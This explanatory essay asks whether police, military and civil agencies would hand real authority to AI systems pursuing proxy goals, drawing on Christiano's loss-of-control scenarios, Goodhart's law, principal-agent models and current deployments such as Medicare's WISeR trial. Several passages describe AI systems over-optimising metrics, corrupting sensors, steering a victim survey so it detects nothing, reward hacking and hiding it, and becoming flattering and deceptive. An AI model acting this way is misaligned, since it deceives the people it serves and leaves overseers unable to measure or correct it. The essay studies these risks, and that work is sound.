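# Would police, armed forces and government agencies hand real power to AI systems that pursue the wrong goal?

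## What is the worry, and what counts as handing over real power?

Governments act through agencies such as police forces, ministries, benefits offices, court services and armies. Much of their work consists of making large numbers of decisions, like which streets a patrol car should cover or which benefit claims to investigate, and software can inform those decisions or make them outright. Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence fear that agencies will hand more and more of this authority to AI systems that pursue a measurable stand-in for what the public wants, and that by the time the damage is clear nobody will be able to repair it. Whether agencies would hand over this authority depends on budgets, laws, voters and office habits at least as much as on the technology.

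In March 2019 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), described the worry in a post called *What failure looks like*. Part I describes a slow loss of control to systems that are very good at increasing measurable quantities, and Part II describes systems that expand their own influence. He offered this account as an alternative to the stock picture of catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious machine surprises its makers and overwhelms everyone else.

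### Goals that are easy to measure

Both parts concern optimising systems, which have a score and a way of searching for actions that raise it. In machine learning, the search runs by trial and error. Engineers let a program try something, measure the score, adjust the program slightly in whichever direction did better, and repeat this very many times. Nobody tells the program how to succeed, and nothing in the procedure refers to why anyone cared about the score.

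Trial and error needs a result that arrives soon and that somebody can measure. Christiano gives the example of a voter called Bob. Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can test different messages on him and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less use for helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. The helper has to understand what she is doing and why it should turn out well. The post draws similar contrasts between raising reported life satisfaction and helping people live well, and between reducing reported crimes and reducing crime. Institutions already tend to favour the goals they can measure. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen the gap between how effectively they pursue those goals and how effectively they pursue others, since it can test far more strategies than any human staff could.

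A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal. Agencies cannot do without proxies, and for a while a proxy and its goal usually move together. For example, complaints about the police would probably fall if policing improved. In Christiano's police example, law enforcement drives down complaints and raises citizens' reported sense of security, presumably through better service at first. Eventually, he writes, the gains come from "creating a false sense of security", hiding failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens.

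A system can switch from reducing grievances to discouraging complaints without malice, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 1,000 residents a year have a grievance and one in five complains, which makes 200 complaints. If better policing cuts the number with a grievance to 800, complaints drop to 160. If a longer form and a colder reception halve the share who complain, complaints drop to 100, but all 1,000 residents still have a grievance. A system that scores complaints alone will discourage them whenever that is easier than improving the service, as it will be once the simplest improvements have been made. This is over-optimisation, which means pushing a proxy so hard that it improves while the goal behind it stalls or gets worse. Human police officers have done this with crime figures without AI.

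What a system would do to achieve its objective depends on how much it can influence and how far ahead the objective extends. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) considers an AI police service with limited resources that minimises the number of complaints before the end of the day. The service would not run an advertising campaign to persuade the public that complaining is useless, because the campaign would not reduce complaints in time. It might still offer better protection to people who file no complaints.

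Christiano expects people to notice failures like these for a time and to respond with better proxies and ad hoc restrictions. His later *Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes such repairs in detail. People catch their AI systems committing fraud and penalise them, add cameras, and audit the auditors. The repairs work, but each one enlarges a system of surveillance and automated enforcement that people can judge only by whether it reports trouble. By the end it reports none, because machines have corrupted the sensors. Christiano considers the story pessimistic because alignment is somewhat harder and the outcome worse than he expects, even though society copes more competently than he would predict.

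### Orders that nobody carries out

Part II of the 2019 post adds a different mechanism, which starts from the fact that training favours whatever scores well. A system that pursued influence for its own ends would also score well, because good scores are a way to obtain influence. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems. He describes a violent ending, in which automated systems fail one after another during a shock such as a war or natural disaster, and then says that people could meet a similar fate without any open catastrophe. This second route bears most directly on government. As police forces, bureaucracies and militaries automate, human control comes to depend on a complicated apparatus, until leaders find that "despite their nominal authority they don't actually have control". For example, military commanders issue an order and nothing happens,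 and when they try to respond, the response runs into the same problem.

Both mechanisms differ from obedience to a bad order. Suppose a minister tells a system to identify the organisers of lawful protests, and it does so accurately. The system is working as the minister intends, but the order is wrong, and the familiar remedies are courts, elections and officials who refuse. A misaligned system pursues something other than what people intended when they set its task. For example, a police chief who wants safer streets might score a system on reducing complaints, and it might make residents too frightened to complain. Unlike the minister, the chief would want the system to stop if shown what it was doing.

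The distinction is less clear when the chief's own career depends on the complaint figures, because a system that suppresses complaints then helps the chief at the public's expense. For a question about state power, the intention that matters is surely the agency's public purpose, and on that reading the system is misaligned even though the person in charge of it is content. Clarke suspects that the story in Part I could happen even if researchers solved the technical problem of making AI systems try to do what their operators want, and cases like this one suggest how it could.

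### Four premises

Applied to agencies, the argument comes down to four premises:

1. Agencies deploy optimising systems in work that matters.
2. Those systems gain real authority, that is, effective control over decisions.
3. The systems' objective differs from the intended one.
4. Nobody corrects this in time.

Each premise can fail separately. A police force may never get the system through procurement, or may buy it and find that sergeants ignore it. The system may run patrols with an objective so close to the intended one that residents are better off. Even a visibly flawed objective need not make things worse. Rohin Shah, commenting on Clarke's post, doubted that people would on reflection choose higher crime and costs with only human bias over lower crime and costs with algorithmic bias. Or the system may go badly wrong, and an auditor or a court may catch it within the year, as critics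 of Christiano's story expect existing institutions to do.

The argument needs all four premises to hold, so its probability is found by multiplying theirs. As an illustration, if each premise has a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the whole argument has about a 24 per cent chance. The conclusion can therefore be less likely than not even when each premise is more likely than not. The premises also affect one another. Once a system has real authority, the people who would have to notice its errors may have stopped doing the work themselves, which makes correction harder, and the situation may become hard to reverse. Evidence for one premise is also only weak evidence for the next. A signed contract for police software establishes that the software is being deployed, but not that anyone on the force has lost control of anything.

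### Formal and real authority

To test the premise about real authority, we need a definition that does not depend on the wording of a contract or statute. Aghion and Tirole (1997) provided one for economics in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They define formal authority as the right to decide, and real authority as effective control over decisions, whoever holds that right. They observe that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

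Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must settle on a project. The superior investigates, at some cost in effort, and with probability *E* learns which project suits her best. The subordinate learns his own favourite with probability *e*. When she knows the answer, she decides. When only he knows, she accepts his proposal, because choosing blind would risk something worse. Her expected benefit, before the cost of investigating, is

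*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

where *B* is the value of the project she would choose herself and *α*, a number above 0 and at most 1, measures how well his favourite serves her aims. The subordinate has real authority in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of all cases, although the formal right never leaves the superior.

Suppose the subordinate is software that always has a proposal ready (*e* = 1), and a police sergeant has time to look into one patrol roster in ten (*E* = 0.1). She signs every roster, but the software determines nine out of ten. Even a diligent sergeant would do this, because accepting unexamined proposals is her best course as long as *α* is above zero. But the model assumes that *α* is fixed and that she knows its value. In Christiano's story, *α* shrinks as the proxy diverges from the goal, and the sergeant has no sign of this because she sees only the proxy.

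Aghion and Tirole also ask what increases a subordinate's real authority when the superior keeps formal authority. Overload and urgency do, because both leave the superior less time to investigate. Good performance measurement does too, because a superior who can reward results has less reason to monitor how the subordinate gets them. They cite General Electric in the 1980s, where head office ran the mature businesses through budgets and bonuses and paid them little attention, but involved itself closely in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. The parallel with AI is loose, because software does not work for a bonus. Still, it suggests that an agency would reduce its monitoring most on tasks with a simple numerical measure of success, which are also the tasks where over-optimisation is most likely.

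Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, add an AI to the same model and find that the better the AI is, the less effort the human working with it makes. They worry that people will "fall asleep at the wheel". Effort falls most when the AI holds the formal right to decide, so leaving the final decision to a person preserves some of it. However, their basic model assumes that an AI which finds an answer picks the one its principal wants. A misaligned AI would violate this assumption, and the loss of human effort would then do more harm, because that effort was also the check on the AI.

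A system can also steer a decision by controlling what the decision-maker sees. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, says that in science, whoever selects the evidence and the alternatives can shape a choice without any right to approve it. Software that drew up a list of six streets could likewise shape a sergeant's decision, even if the sergeant picked freely from the list.

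### Five levels of delegation

Engineers have long graded how work is divided between people and machines. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale in 1978, and the Society of Automotive Engineers later adopted six levels for self-driving cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposed five levels for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by taking actions in software. The levels are based on the user's role, which shrinks from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. A scale for agencies works better if it is based on what happens to the system's output. The table shows five such levels for an invented police task, choosing which streets to patrol.

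| Level | The system's role | Choosing the streets | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Informs | It maps last month's reported burglaries | The sergeant chooses the streets |
| 2 | Recommends | It ranks the streets and drafts tonight's roster | The sergeant signs the roster or rewrites it |
| 3 | Decides unless a person objects | It sends the roster to the cars at six o'clock | The sergeant has until six to stop it |
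| 4 | Decides without review of each case | It redirects cars throughout the night | An inspector reads the monthly totals |
| 5 | Also sets priorities or rules for others | It fixes how much a burglary counts against a complaint, and every station plans its shifts accordingly | The chief can change its objective or switch it off |

The chief may keep formal authority at every level in the table, even if real authority passes to the software at a much earlier level. A sergeant who signs every draft roster without reading it has given up real authority at level 2, although the rulebook still describes the software as advisory.

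Level 4 resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation: the subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior evaluates the results and can call a halt, though halting is disruptive. A sensible superior therefore intervenes only when the loss from not intervening outweighs the disruption. This works well against blunders but poorly against a proxy that drifts a little every month, because the loss in any one month may never be large enough to justify intervening. Level 5 is closest to Christiano's picture, because the system also sets goals for people and other systems, and a machine has taken over the job of improving the proxies.

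Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes scales like this because a single line from human control to automation makes every gain in one look like a loss in the other. He prefers to rate the two separately. Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people took his levels. Shneiderman's objection carries weight for agencies. A force whose level 4 system keeps full logs and has a stop button that officers actually use may control its patrols better than one whose exhausted sergeant approves level 2 rosters. Feng and colleagues add that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, because developers can build a very capable system that must consult its user before each action. Better AI therefore does not move an agency down the table by itself. The agency moves when someone chooses the next level, or when practice reaches that level without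 anyone noticing.

The level written into the rules is therefore only a first clue to who holds power. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, reviewers need adequate information, competence and time, and must be able in practice to refuse or stop an action. An agency has handed over real power when a system's output decides ordinary cases and nobody with the right to reverse it meets those conditions. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but a low count is ambiguous. A sergeant who changes one roster in a hundred may be approving them without checking, or may have good software. To find out which, a force could have experienced officers draw up a random sample of rosters without seeing the system's versions, then compare both sets using a measure that the force does not produce itself, such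 as a survey of victims.

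## What goes wrong when an agency's target is pursued too hard?

Social scientists described in the 1960s and 1970s what goes wrong when people pursue targets. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. If a central bank bases a rule on two quantities that have moved together, for example, banks and traders may behave differently under the rule and break the pattern. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a society uses an indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator distorts the work it is meant to help monitor. The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

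In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, fearing plague, paid a bounty for every dead rat and later for every tail. People handed in thousands of tails, but live rats without tails began to appear in the city, and some residents bred rats for the income. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their now worthless rats and the population surged. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) discuss this case alongside many others, including the American use of body counts to measure progress in Vietnam. They argue that whenever people reward or select on an imperfect measure, they create pressure that makes it a worse guide to the goal. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat. If a ministry promotes the station chiefs with the lowest crime figures, chiefs who record crime loosely will rise, even if each sincerely thinks his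 methods are sound. But the failure is often only partial, and it happens only where nothing counterbalances the pressure. This tendency, known as Goodhart's law, is therefore a reason to expect trouble from a police target, but it does not predict how much.

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) identifies four weaknesses that make targets fail when they are pursued too hard. First, a measure may be only loosely correlated with the goal, and the correlation weakens among the highest scorers. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, for example, but the tallest players are rarely the best. Second, the measure may accompany the goal without causing it. If a teacher gives marks for asking questions, students ask more questions but learn less. Third, an organisation may have chosen the measure because it was easy to collect. Fourth, the people who set the goal may disagree about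 what they want. This is especially a problem for police forces, because residents of one street may want more stops and searches while their neighbours want fewer, and crime figures can't resolve that disagreement.

### Effort follows the measure

A target can make an organisation worse at its job even if everyone reports honestly. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, started from a puzzle about pay: why do so many employers offer fixed wages when they could measure output and reward it? In their model a worker divides his attention among several tasks, and the employer sees only imperfect signals of how each one went. The employer sets the rewards so as to make the following as large as possible:

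*B* − *C* − ½*rV*

Here *B* is the value of the work, *C* is the burden of the effort on the worker, *r* is his dislike of risk and *V* is the variance of his pay, which grows when pay depends on noisy measurements. The employer cannot choose the worker's efforts directly, because the worker will divide his attention however suits him best under the rewards offered.

In the main version of the model, how hard the work is for the worker depends only on the total attention he gives it, so moving an hour from an unrewarded task to a rewarded one earns him money and is no harder for him. The case for rewarding any task therefore gets weaker as the tasks that compete with it get harder to measure, and a fixed wage can be the best contract available. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to paying teachers by test scores. Critics of such schemes fear that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking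 and writing to drill the skills that appear on the test.

In the model, an employer can also do things besides changing the pay, such as forbidding the activities that compete for attention. The employer can also put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that a strong reward for the first doesn't draw effort away from the second. For a police force, that might mean that the officers whom the chief judges on crime no longer record it.

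A fixed wage gets useful work only from people who would do some of it without a bonus. There is no obvious counterpart to a fixed wage for a program that learns by trial and error, because it needs a score to learn. The nearest equivalent may be to train the program to copy what good officers do. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish between objectives that score outcomes, which they call consequentialist, and objectives that score the actions themselves. Copying is safer in their account, but it gives up the main attraction of a very capable system, the chance of finding solutions that no human knows.

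### When maximising a proxy does harm

Proxies often work well enough, so it matters when they stop working. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied this with a simple model in which the world is a list of features that people value. More of each feature is better, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. A machine receives a proxy that counts only some of the features, and it raises its score on that proxy step by step.

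They prove that if this process settles, every uncounted feature ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could give up a little of it, use the freed resources to raise a counted feature, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

Their illustration is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four features, none of which can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best total is 20, with each feature at 5. A machine that maximizes only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and cuts the others to zero, for a total of about 14. Early on, the total can rise along with revenue and engagement, because the machine can increase those two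 without reducing the others. The total falls later, when the machine can increase them further only by reducing diversity and well-being.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the true value must eventually fall below any given level if two conditions hold. First, at least one uncounted feature must be able to fall far enough. Second, the set of achievable states above any given level of value must be compact, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

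In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because a limit on how far the neglected feature can fall can prevent the harm. In Neth's example, a machine maximises happiness and ignores beauty, until happiness reaches about 4.25 and beauty is at zero. If both started at 3, the total has fallen from 6 to about 4.25, and the world is worse. If both started at 2, the total has risen from 4, and the world is slightly better, although compactness holds in both cases. The condition is too strong because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can surely fail in those cases too.

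Neth proposes two conditions instead. Under Minimal Balance, the best achievable state has at least one uncounted feature above its minimum, so a machine that maximises the proxy will miss that state. The more demanding condition, Actual Balance, requires that some uncounted feature is above its minimum today, and that any achievable state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today. When Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

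An agency could use Actual Balance as a rough test of a proposed target. For example, crime figures leave out whether residents can get help from the police. The condition holds if no achievable fall in those figures would make up for losing that ability entirely. But the theorem concerns the long run and does not show when the damage would occur. It also assumes that the optimiser controls the features in question. For example, a patrol planner cannot sacrifice residents' trust in the police for a better score if it has no way to affect that trust.

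### A worked example with reported crime

Suppose a district has 1,000 crimes a year, victims report half of them, and the police have 10 units of effort to spend. A unit of prevention removes 20 crimes. A unit spent discouraging victims, perhaps with longer forms and unanswered calls, cuts the share who report by 4 percentage points. If *d* units go on discouragement and the rest on prevention, the number of reports is

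(800 + 20*d*)(0.5 − 0.04*d*)

If the police put all their effort into preventing crime, there are 800 crimes and 400 reports. If they put it all into discouraging victims from reporting, there are 1,000 crimes but only 100 reports, so an optimiser that aims only to reduce reports will discourage victims. At the start, a unit of prevention removes 10 reports and a unit of discouragement removes 40. This gap widens as fewer victims report. Once only one victim in ten reports, a unit of prevention still stops 20 crimes but removes only 2 reports, so the target gives the police almost no reason to prevent crime.

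The police could also be scored on an independent measure, such as a survey asking residents whether they tried to report a crime and gave up. Their score counts reports and should be as low as possible, so each unit of discouragement the survey finds would add a penalty of *f* reports. Full discouragement then scores 100 + 10*f*, while full prevention still scores 400, so the optimiser switches to prevention once *f* exceeds 30. No mixture of the two scores better than both extremes, because each unit of discouragement increases the benefit of the next one.

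| Units on prevention / discouragement | Crimes | Reports | Score with a penalty of 25 | Score with a penalty of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 800 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 9 / 1 | 820 | 377 | 402 | 412 |
| 5 / 5 | 900 | 270 | 395 | 445 |
| 1 / 9 | 980 | 137 | 362 | 452 |
| 0 / 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 350 | 450 |

The threshold of 30 applies only if the survey finds all the discouragement. If it finds half, the penalty has to exceed 60. An agency can therefore strengthen the check by raising the penalty or improving the survey, but a large penalty may achieve nothing if the survey is poor.

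### Police officers and their targets

Social scientists have long suspected police forces of improving their figures instead of their work. In 1969 Campbell warned that using statistics as public indicators could lead to "politically motivated changes in record keeping." *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, an early study of this problem, examined crime data for Washington, D.C., in detail and compared them with data from other cities to see how much the political importance of crime figures affected the figures themselves.

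In the 1990s the New York police put more pressure on local commanders by introducing CompStat, a system of regular meetings at which senior officers question them about their latest crime figures. This gives commanders a motive to record a theft as lost property. But a force can adopt a target without pursuing it very hard. Researchers who did fieldwork in three American city departments found that all three had adopted CompStat largely to appear progressive and successful, and had fitted it around their existing routines. It worked less well as a rigorous way to judge performance. Such a force is unlikely to over-optimise its numbers because it makes little effort to improve them, but it would lose that protection if it trained an AI system to optimise them.

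The evidence from Los Angeles is firmer, and it concerns complaints, as Christiano's police example does. In 1998, after a scandal over illegal acts by an anti-gang squad, the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) began to investigate every complaint against an officer automatically. Complaints tripled between 1997 and 2000, and far more officers lost their jobs or faced suspension. Prendergast (2021), in *Drive and Wave*, measured officers' response by the number of arrests per crime. By 2002 it had fallen 40 per cent across all crimes, and 29 per cent for the category that includes the most serious offences. Officers were staying in their cars, a practice they called "drive and wave".

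Crime in the city might have changed for other reasons, so Prendergast compared the LAPD with forces that had not changed their rules. The ratio of arrests to crimes hardly moved at the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which polices other parts of the area, or at nine of its stations surrounded by LAPD territory. The FBI and the highway patrol also make arrests inside LAPD territory, with no similar dip. Within the LAPD, 17 of 18 stations saw a fall.

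In November 2002 the department reversed course and let commanding officers dismiss complaints they considered frivolous. Arrests per crime began to rise at once and were back at their 1998 level by 2006, although the rate for the more serious category recovered only half of its fall. Street stops rose by 70 per cent and the use of force per crime by 35 per cent. The department did not publicise the new rule, so a change in residents' behaviour is unlikely to explain these increases.

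Prendergast's explanation resembles that of Holmstrom and Milgrom. An officer who confronts a suspect may make an arrest, but the encounter may get out of hand and lead to a complaint. An officer who drives past avoids that risk, and the victim of the crime has little chance of getting him punished for it. The new rule gave suspects' complaints much more weight and left the weight of victims' complaints roughly unchanged. Prendergast therefore recommends strengthening both together. As in the worked example, the department needed a second measure to detect officers who did well on the first by driving past suspects.

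Excessive force may have produced some of the earlier arrests, so the fall in arrests was not entirely a loss. The effect on crime is less certain. Homicides in LAPD territory rose 49 per cent between 1998 and 2002 while they stayed flat in the sheriff's areas, then fell 30 per cent over three years while they rose in the sheriff's areas. Prendergast believes that the rules had an effect but cautions that homicide in the two areas had been following different trends before 1998. The department relaxed its rule after more than four years because of a backlog of complaints, not because arrests had fallen.

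### What a more capable system changes

The officers in Los Angeles did not need to search far for their solution. A capable AI system could compare many more strategies, and in the worked example this alone changes the outcome. Suppose the penalty is 25. A force that starts with full prevention and tries one unit of discouragement sees its score worsen from 400 to 402, so it probably gives up the experiment. Discouragement starts to improve the score only after the force has moved four units. If forces usually experiment in small steps, a penalty that is too weak in theory may still keep them from turning to discouragement. A system that calculates every mixture finds that full discouragement scores 350 and chooses it.

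The same arithmetic makes it hard for a force to move from discouragement back to prevention. At a penalty of 35, full prevention scores 400 and full discouragement scores 450, where lower is better. But a force that already puts everything into discouragement worsens its score from 450 to 452 if it moves one unit back to prevention. A wide search helps in this direction, because a system that compares every option would switch to full prevention.

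Speed matters because people need time to notice that a target has stopped working. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a machine can reliably do good with an incomplete proxy if people keep revising the proxy, but only if, among other things, the machine doesn't change the world too much between revisions. If the check is a yearly victim survey, officers who change their habits slowly may not have done much harm before the next one. Software that adjusts patrols and call handling every night could run out of honest ways to improve its figures and start using dishonest ones well before then.

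Penalties work only while the system can't interfere with the measure they depend on, and a capable system may be able to. Suppose one unit of effort is enough to stop the survey from finding any residents who gave up on reporting, for instance by steering it away from them. The system can then spend the other nine units discouraging reports, which leaves 1,000 crimes and 140 reports. This scores better than full prevention however large the penalty is, because the survey finds nothing to penalise.

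Barring software from redesigning complaint forms or choosing whom to survey is a real safeguard, but even a narrow system may be able to improve its score dishonestly. According to Prendergast, police often learn of narcotics offences only because an officer sees one begin. A system that controls only patrol routes and is scored on reducing recorded crime could therefore improve its score by sending cars away from the places where people sell drugs.

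Marklund and colleagues compare an untrained robot, which is useless but harmless because it falls over and lies there, with a superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary score. The superintelligent robot would rearrange the world to maximise its score, and the result would probably be terrible. They define a catastrophe as an outcome worse than a threshold set between these two. They then prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed outcome-based objective will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The system is dangerous because it is competent. In their example of a coding system for a power grid, a system that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted.

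This theorem is weak evidence about the software agencies might buy soon, because the system in the model knows its environment, maximises perfectly and has an objective that never changes. The paper also finds that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount both avoids the catastrophe and produces something valuable. A police force that bought a less capable patrol planner might get most of the real improvement with less of the risk.

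Reward hacking is when a system exploits a loophole in its objective. Marklund and colleagues note that most examples in earlier work were benign, but the collections they cite date from 2015 to 2019. Neth points to experiments published in 2025 in which language models hacked their rewards in coding and problem-solving tasks and obscured what they had done. Neth also cites work suggesting that models trained on users' approval become flattering and deceptive because users like the results. The worry about police complaints is similar, since there too the score is how satisfied people say they are. These experiments make the first step of the argument more plausible, because the systems found loopholes without being asked to. They do not show how often a system in a real agency would find and exploit one, or how long staff would take to notice.

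### Repairing the target

The simplest fix in theory is to stop the machine from affecting anything the proxy leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, but they admit that protecting all the other features is hard when the list is long and partly unknown. They also suggest revising the proxy so that it always includes whatever currently matters most. Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and its importance, and an agency that could do that would have little need for a proxy.

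Neth's more modest proposal is to use the best proxy available and stop when things get worse. The agency only has to know whether things are getting better or worse, and Neth considers this plausible for public policy. The proposal can still fail if the harm arrives late, if something else is making matters worse at the same time, or if legal and institutional reasons keep the agency from stopping. In Los Angeles, the cause was hard to identify. A police chief who saw homicides rising in 2001 could have blamed many things, and the rise could be linked to the complaints rule, even tentatively, only by comparison with a neighbouring force.

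Manheim recommends making measures harder to game. An agency can use several at once, keep some secret, pick among them at random, or choose them after the work is done. He also suggests that designers imagine how people would cheat on a measure before adopting it. Secrecy has drawbacks in the public sector, where the law may require transparency and staff may distrust a test they cannot see.

If engineers include the victim survey in the score used to train an AI system, training pushes the system to do well on the survey, but the system may learn to improve the results without improving what the survey is meant to measure. If they leave it out, the survey is a more reliable check, but nothing in training pushes the system to do well on it. An agency could keep the survey out of training and use it only to decide whether to keep using the system. That works as long as managers don't consult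 it too often. If they reject one system after another until one passes, the one that passes may be the one whose failures the survey doesn't detect.

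## How much authority do AI systems hold in police and civil agencies today?

Over-optimisation by software is a danger only where the software affects what an agency does. The broadest evidence of where agencies use AI comes from lists that some governments publish. In April 2026 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, released the US federal list for 2025. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the total as 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611, about half, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The uses include summarising text, finding patterns in data and running chatbots.

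NASA accounts for about a fifth of the increase across the whole government. It listed 425 uses, which FedScoop, a news site on government technology, calculated as a rise of roughly 2,260 per cent. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the government total had probably grown because of better reporting and more AI, as well as NASA's increase.

The inventory's "high-impact" category is more relevant to authority than the total. It covers uses where the system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. This is close to the definition of real authority, but agencies vary widely in what they disclose as high-impact. High-impact systems must meet minimum risk-management standards, so an agency can avoid work by describing its software as merely advisory.

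The inventory also leaves a lot out. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from certifying their use of ordinary commercial AI products. Other agencies must certify that they use such products but need not list each one unless it is high-impact. Most American police forces are local, so the federal inventory doesn't cover them. The inventory also counts each system as one use regardless of scale, whether it is a chatbot that answers questions about parking or a system that screens a million claims.

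Other countries' records have similar gaps. British departments had published 125 records of algorithmic tools by April 2026, according to the OECD, but the government's pledge to publish them did not cover the public bodies attached to those departments. Australia has required its agencies to publish statements on their use of AI since February 2025. Many are hard to find or uninformative, according to *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decisions. Learning how much authority a system has requires looking at how it works.

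### Police software mostly advises

British police forces that use live facial recognition set up cameras in a street, and software compares each passing face with a watchlist that officers have drawn up. When the similarity between two faces passes a threshold, the software raises an alert. Under the College of Policing's 2022 guidance, an officer then decides whether to stop the person. This is level 1 because the system only provides information. Officers have no reason to check a face that raises no alert, so the software also determines whom they overlook, but people choose the threshold and who is on the watchlist.

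Some American police departments send drones to emergency calls, as Chula Vista, California, began doing in 2018. Software may do much of the flying, but a remote pilot is responsible for the aircraft, and officers who watch the video decide how to respond.

Software that writes police reports has more influence over the result. Draft One, which Axon launched in 2024, uses body-camera audio to draft a report that the officer edits and signs. This is level 2, but a tired officer may sign sentences she would never have written, and prosecutors may later rely on them. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires police forces to keep the first draft. Researchers could compare these drafts with the signed reports to measure how much officers change, which would be better evidence of the software's real authority than the signature.

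Predictive policing is the closest existing counterpart to the patrol planner in the earlier examples, and its use has declined. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol, a program that marked small areas for extra patrols, in 2020, and the company behind it closed at the end of 2023. Other firms still sell software that recommends where to patrol, but commanders can ignore the recommendations. These programs learn from crime records to forecast crime, and a forecast scores well if crime happens where the program predicted, whether or not the patrols prevent any. Sending cars away from drug dealing would therefore not improve a forecasting program's score, though it might improve the score of a program judged on reducing recorded crime.

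### Routine decisions without a person

Civil agencies have gone further with decisions that are simple and numerous. Since 2017, German law has allowed tax offices to issue assessments entirely by computer if nothing in the return needs an official's attention. Taxpayers can object to the result. This is level 4, but the software applies rates and allowances that the legislature has set and does not optimize a score.

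Canada's immigration department sorts visitor visa applications with software whose rules come partly from patterns in past decisions. The software can find a routine applicant eligible without an officer reviewing that decision, but an officer still checks whether the applicant is admissible, for example on security grounds. The software cannot refuse anyone, though it influences who faces closer scrutiny.

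Courts in China use software that finds similar past cases, and in some courts it warns a judge whose draft sentence departs from them. The Supreme People's Court stated in December 2022 that AI output may serve only as a reference and that judges remain responsible for their decisions. A judge can therefore disregard a warning, but this may be difficult if her superiors also see it.

### Medicare's WISeR trial

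Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people, is testing AI on decisions about money and medical care through its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. In traditional Medicare, doctors have rarely had to ask permission before treating a patient. Since 1 January 2026, doctors in six states have had to ask for it for procedures such as steroid injections for back pain, or have their claims reviewed before Medicare pays. Six private companies, one per state, carry out the reviews with the help of AI.

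The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, says AI does not make the final decision to refuse payment, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal, which puts refusals at level 2. The requirement does not mention approvals, so companies may be free to let software grant them on its own.

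Clinicians may have less real authority than the rule implies. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes critics' concern that busy clinicians will defer to the software. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubts. CMS could test for it with a blind comparison like the one for patrol rosters.

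GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS had to submit to Congress. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) quotes GAO's finding that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the contractors. The finding doesn't establish how much authority the contractors' software has, because a contractor could run the same scheme with clerks.

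CMS wants to reduce wasteful treatment, but it pays the companies according to a proxy, the refusals that nobody overturns. For each one, CMS pays the company a share of the procedure's average cost in that region, after a discount and an adjustment for accuracy and speed. A company earns as much from a wrongful refusal as from a correct one if the patient gives up and no audit detects the mistake. Like the police force that is scored on complaints, a company could gain by making it tiresome to object. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, published in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, which campaigns against the scheme, reports that CMS's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

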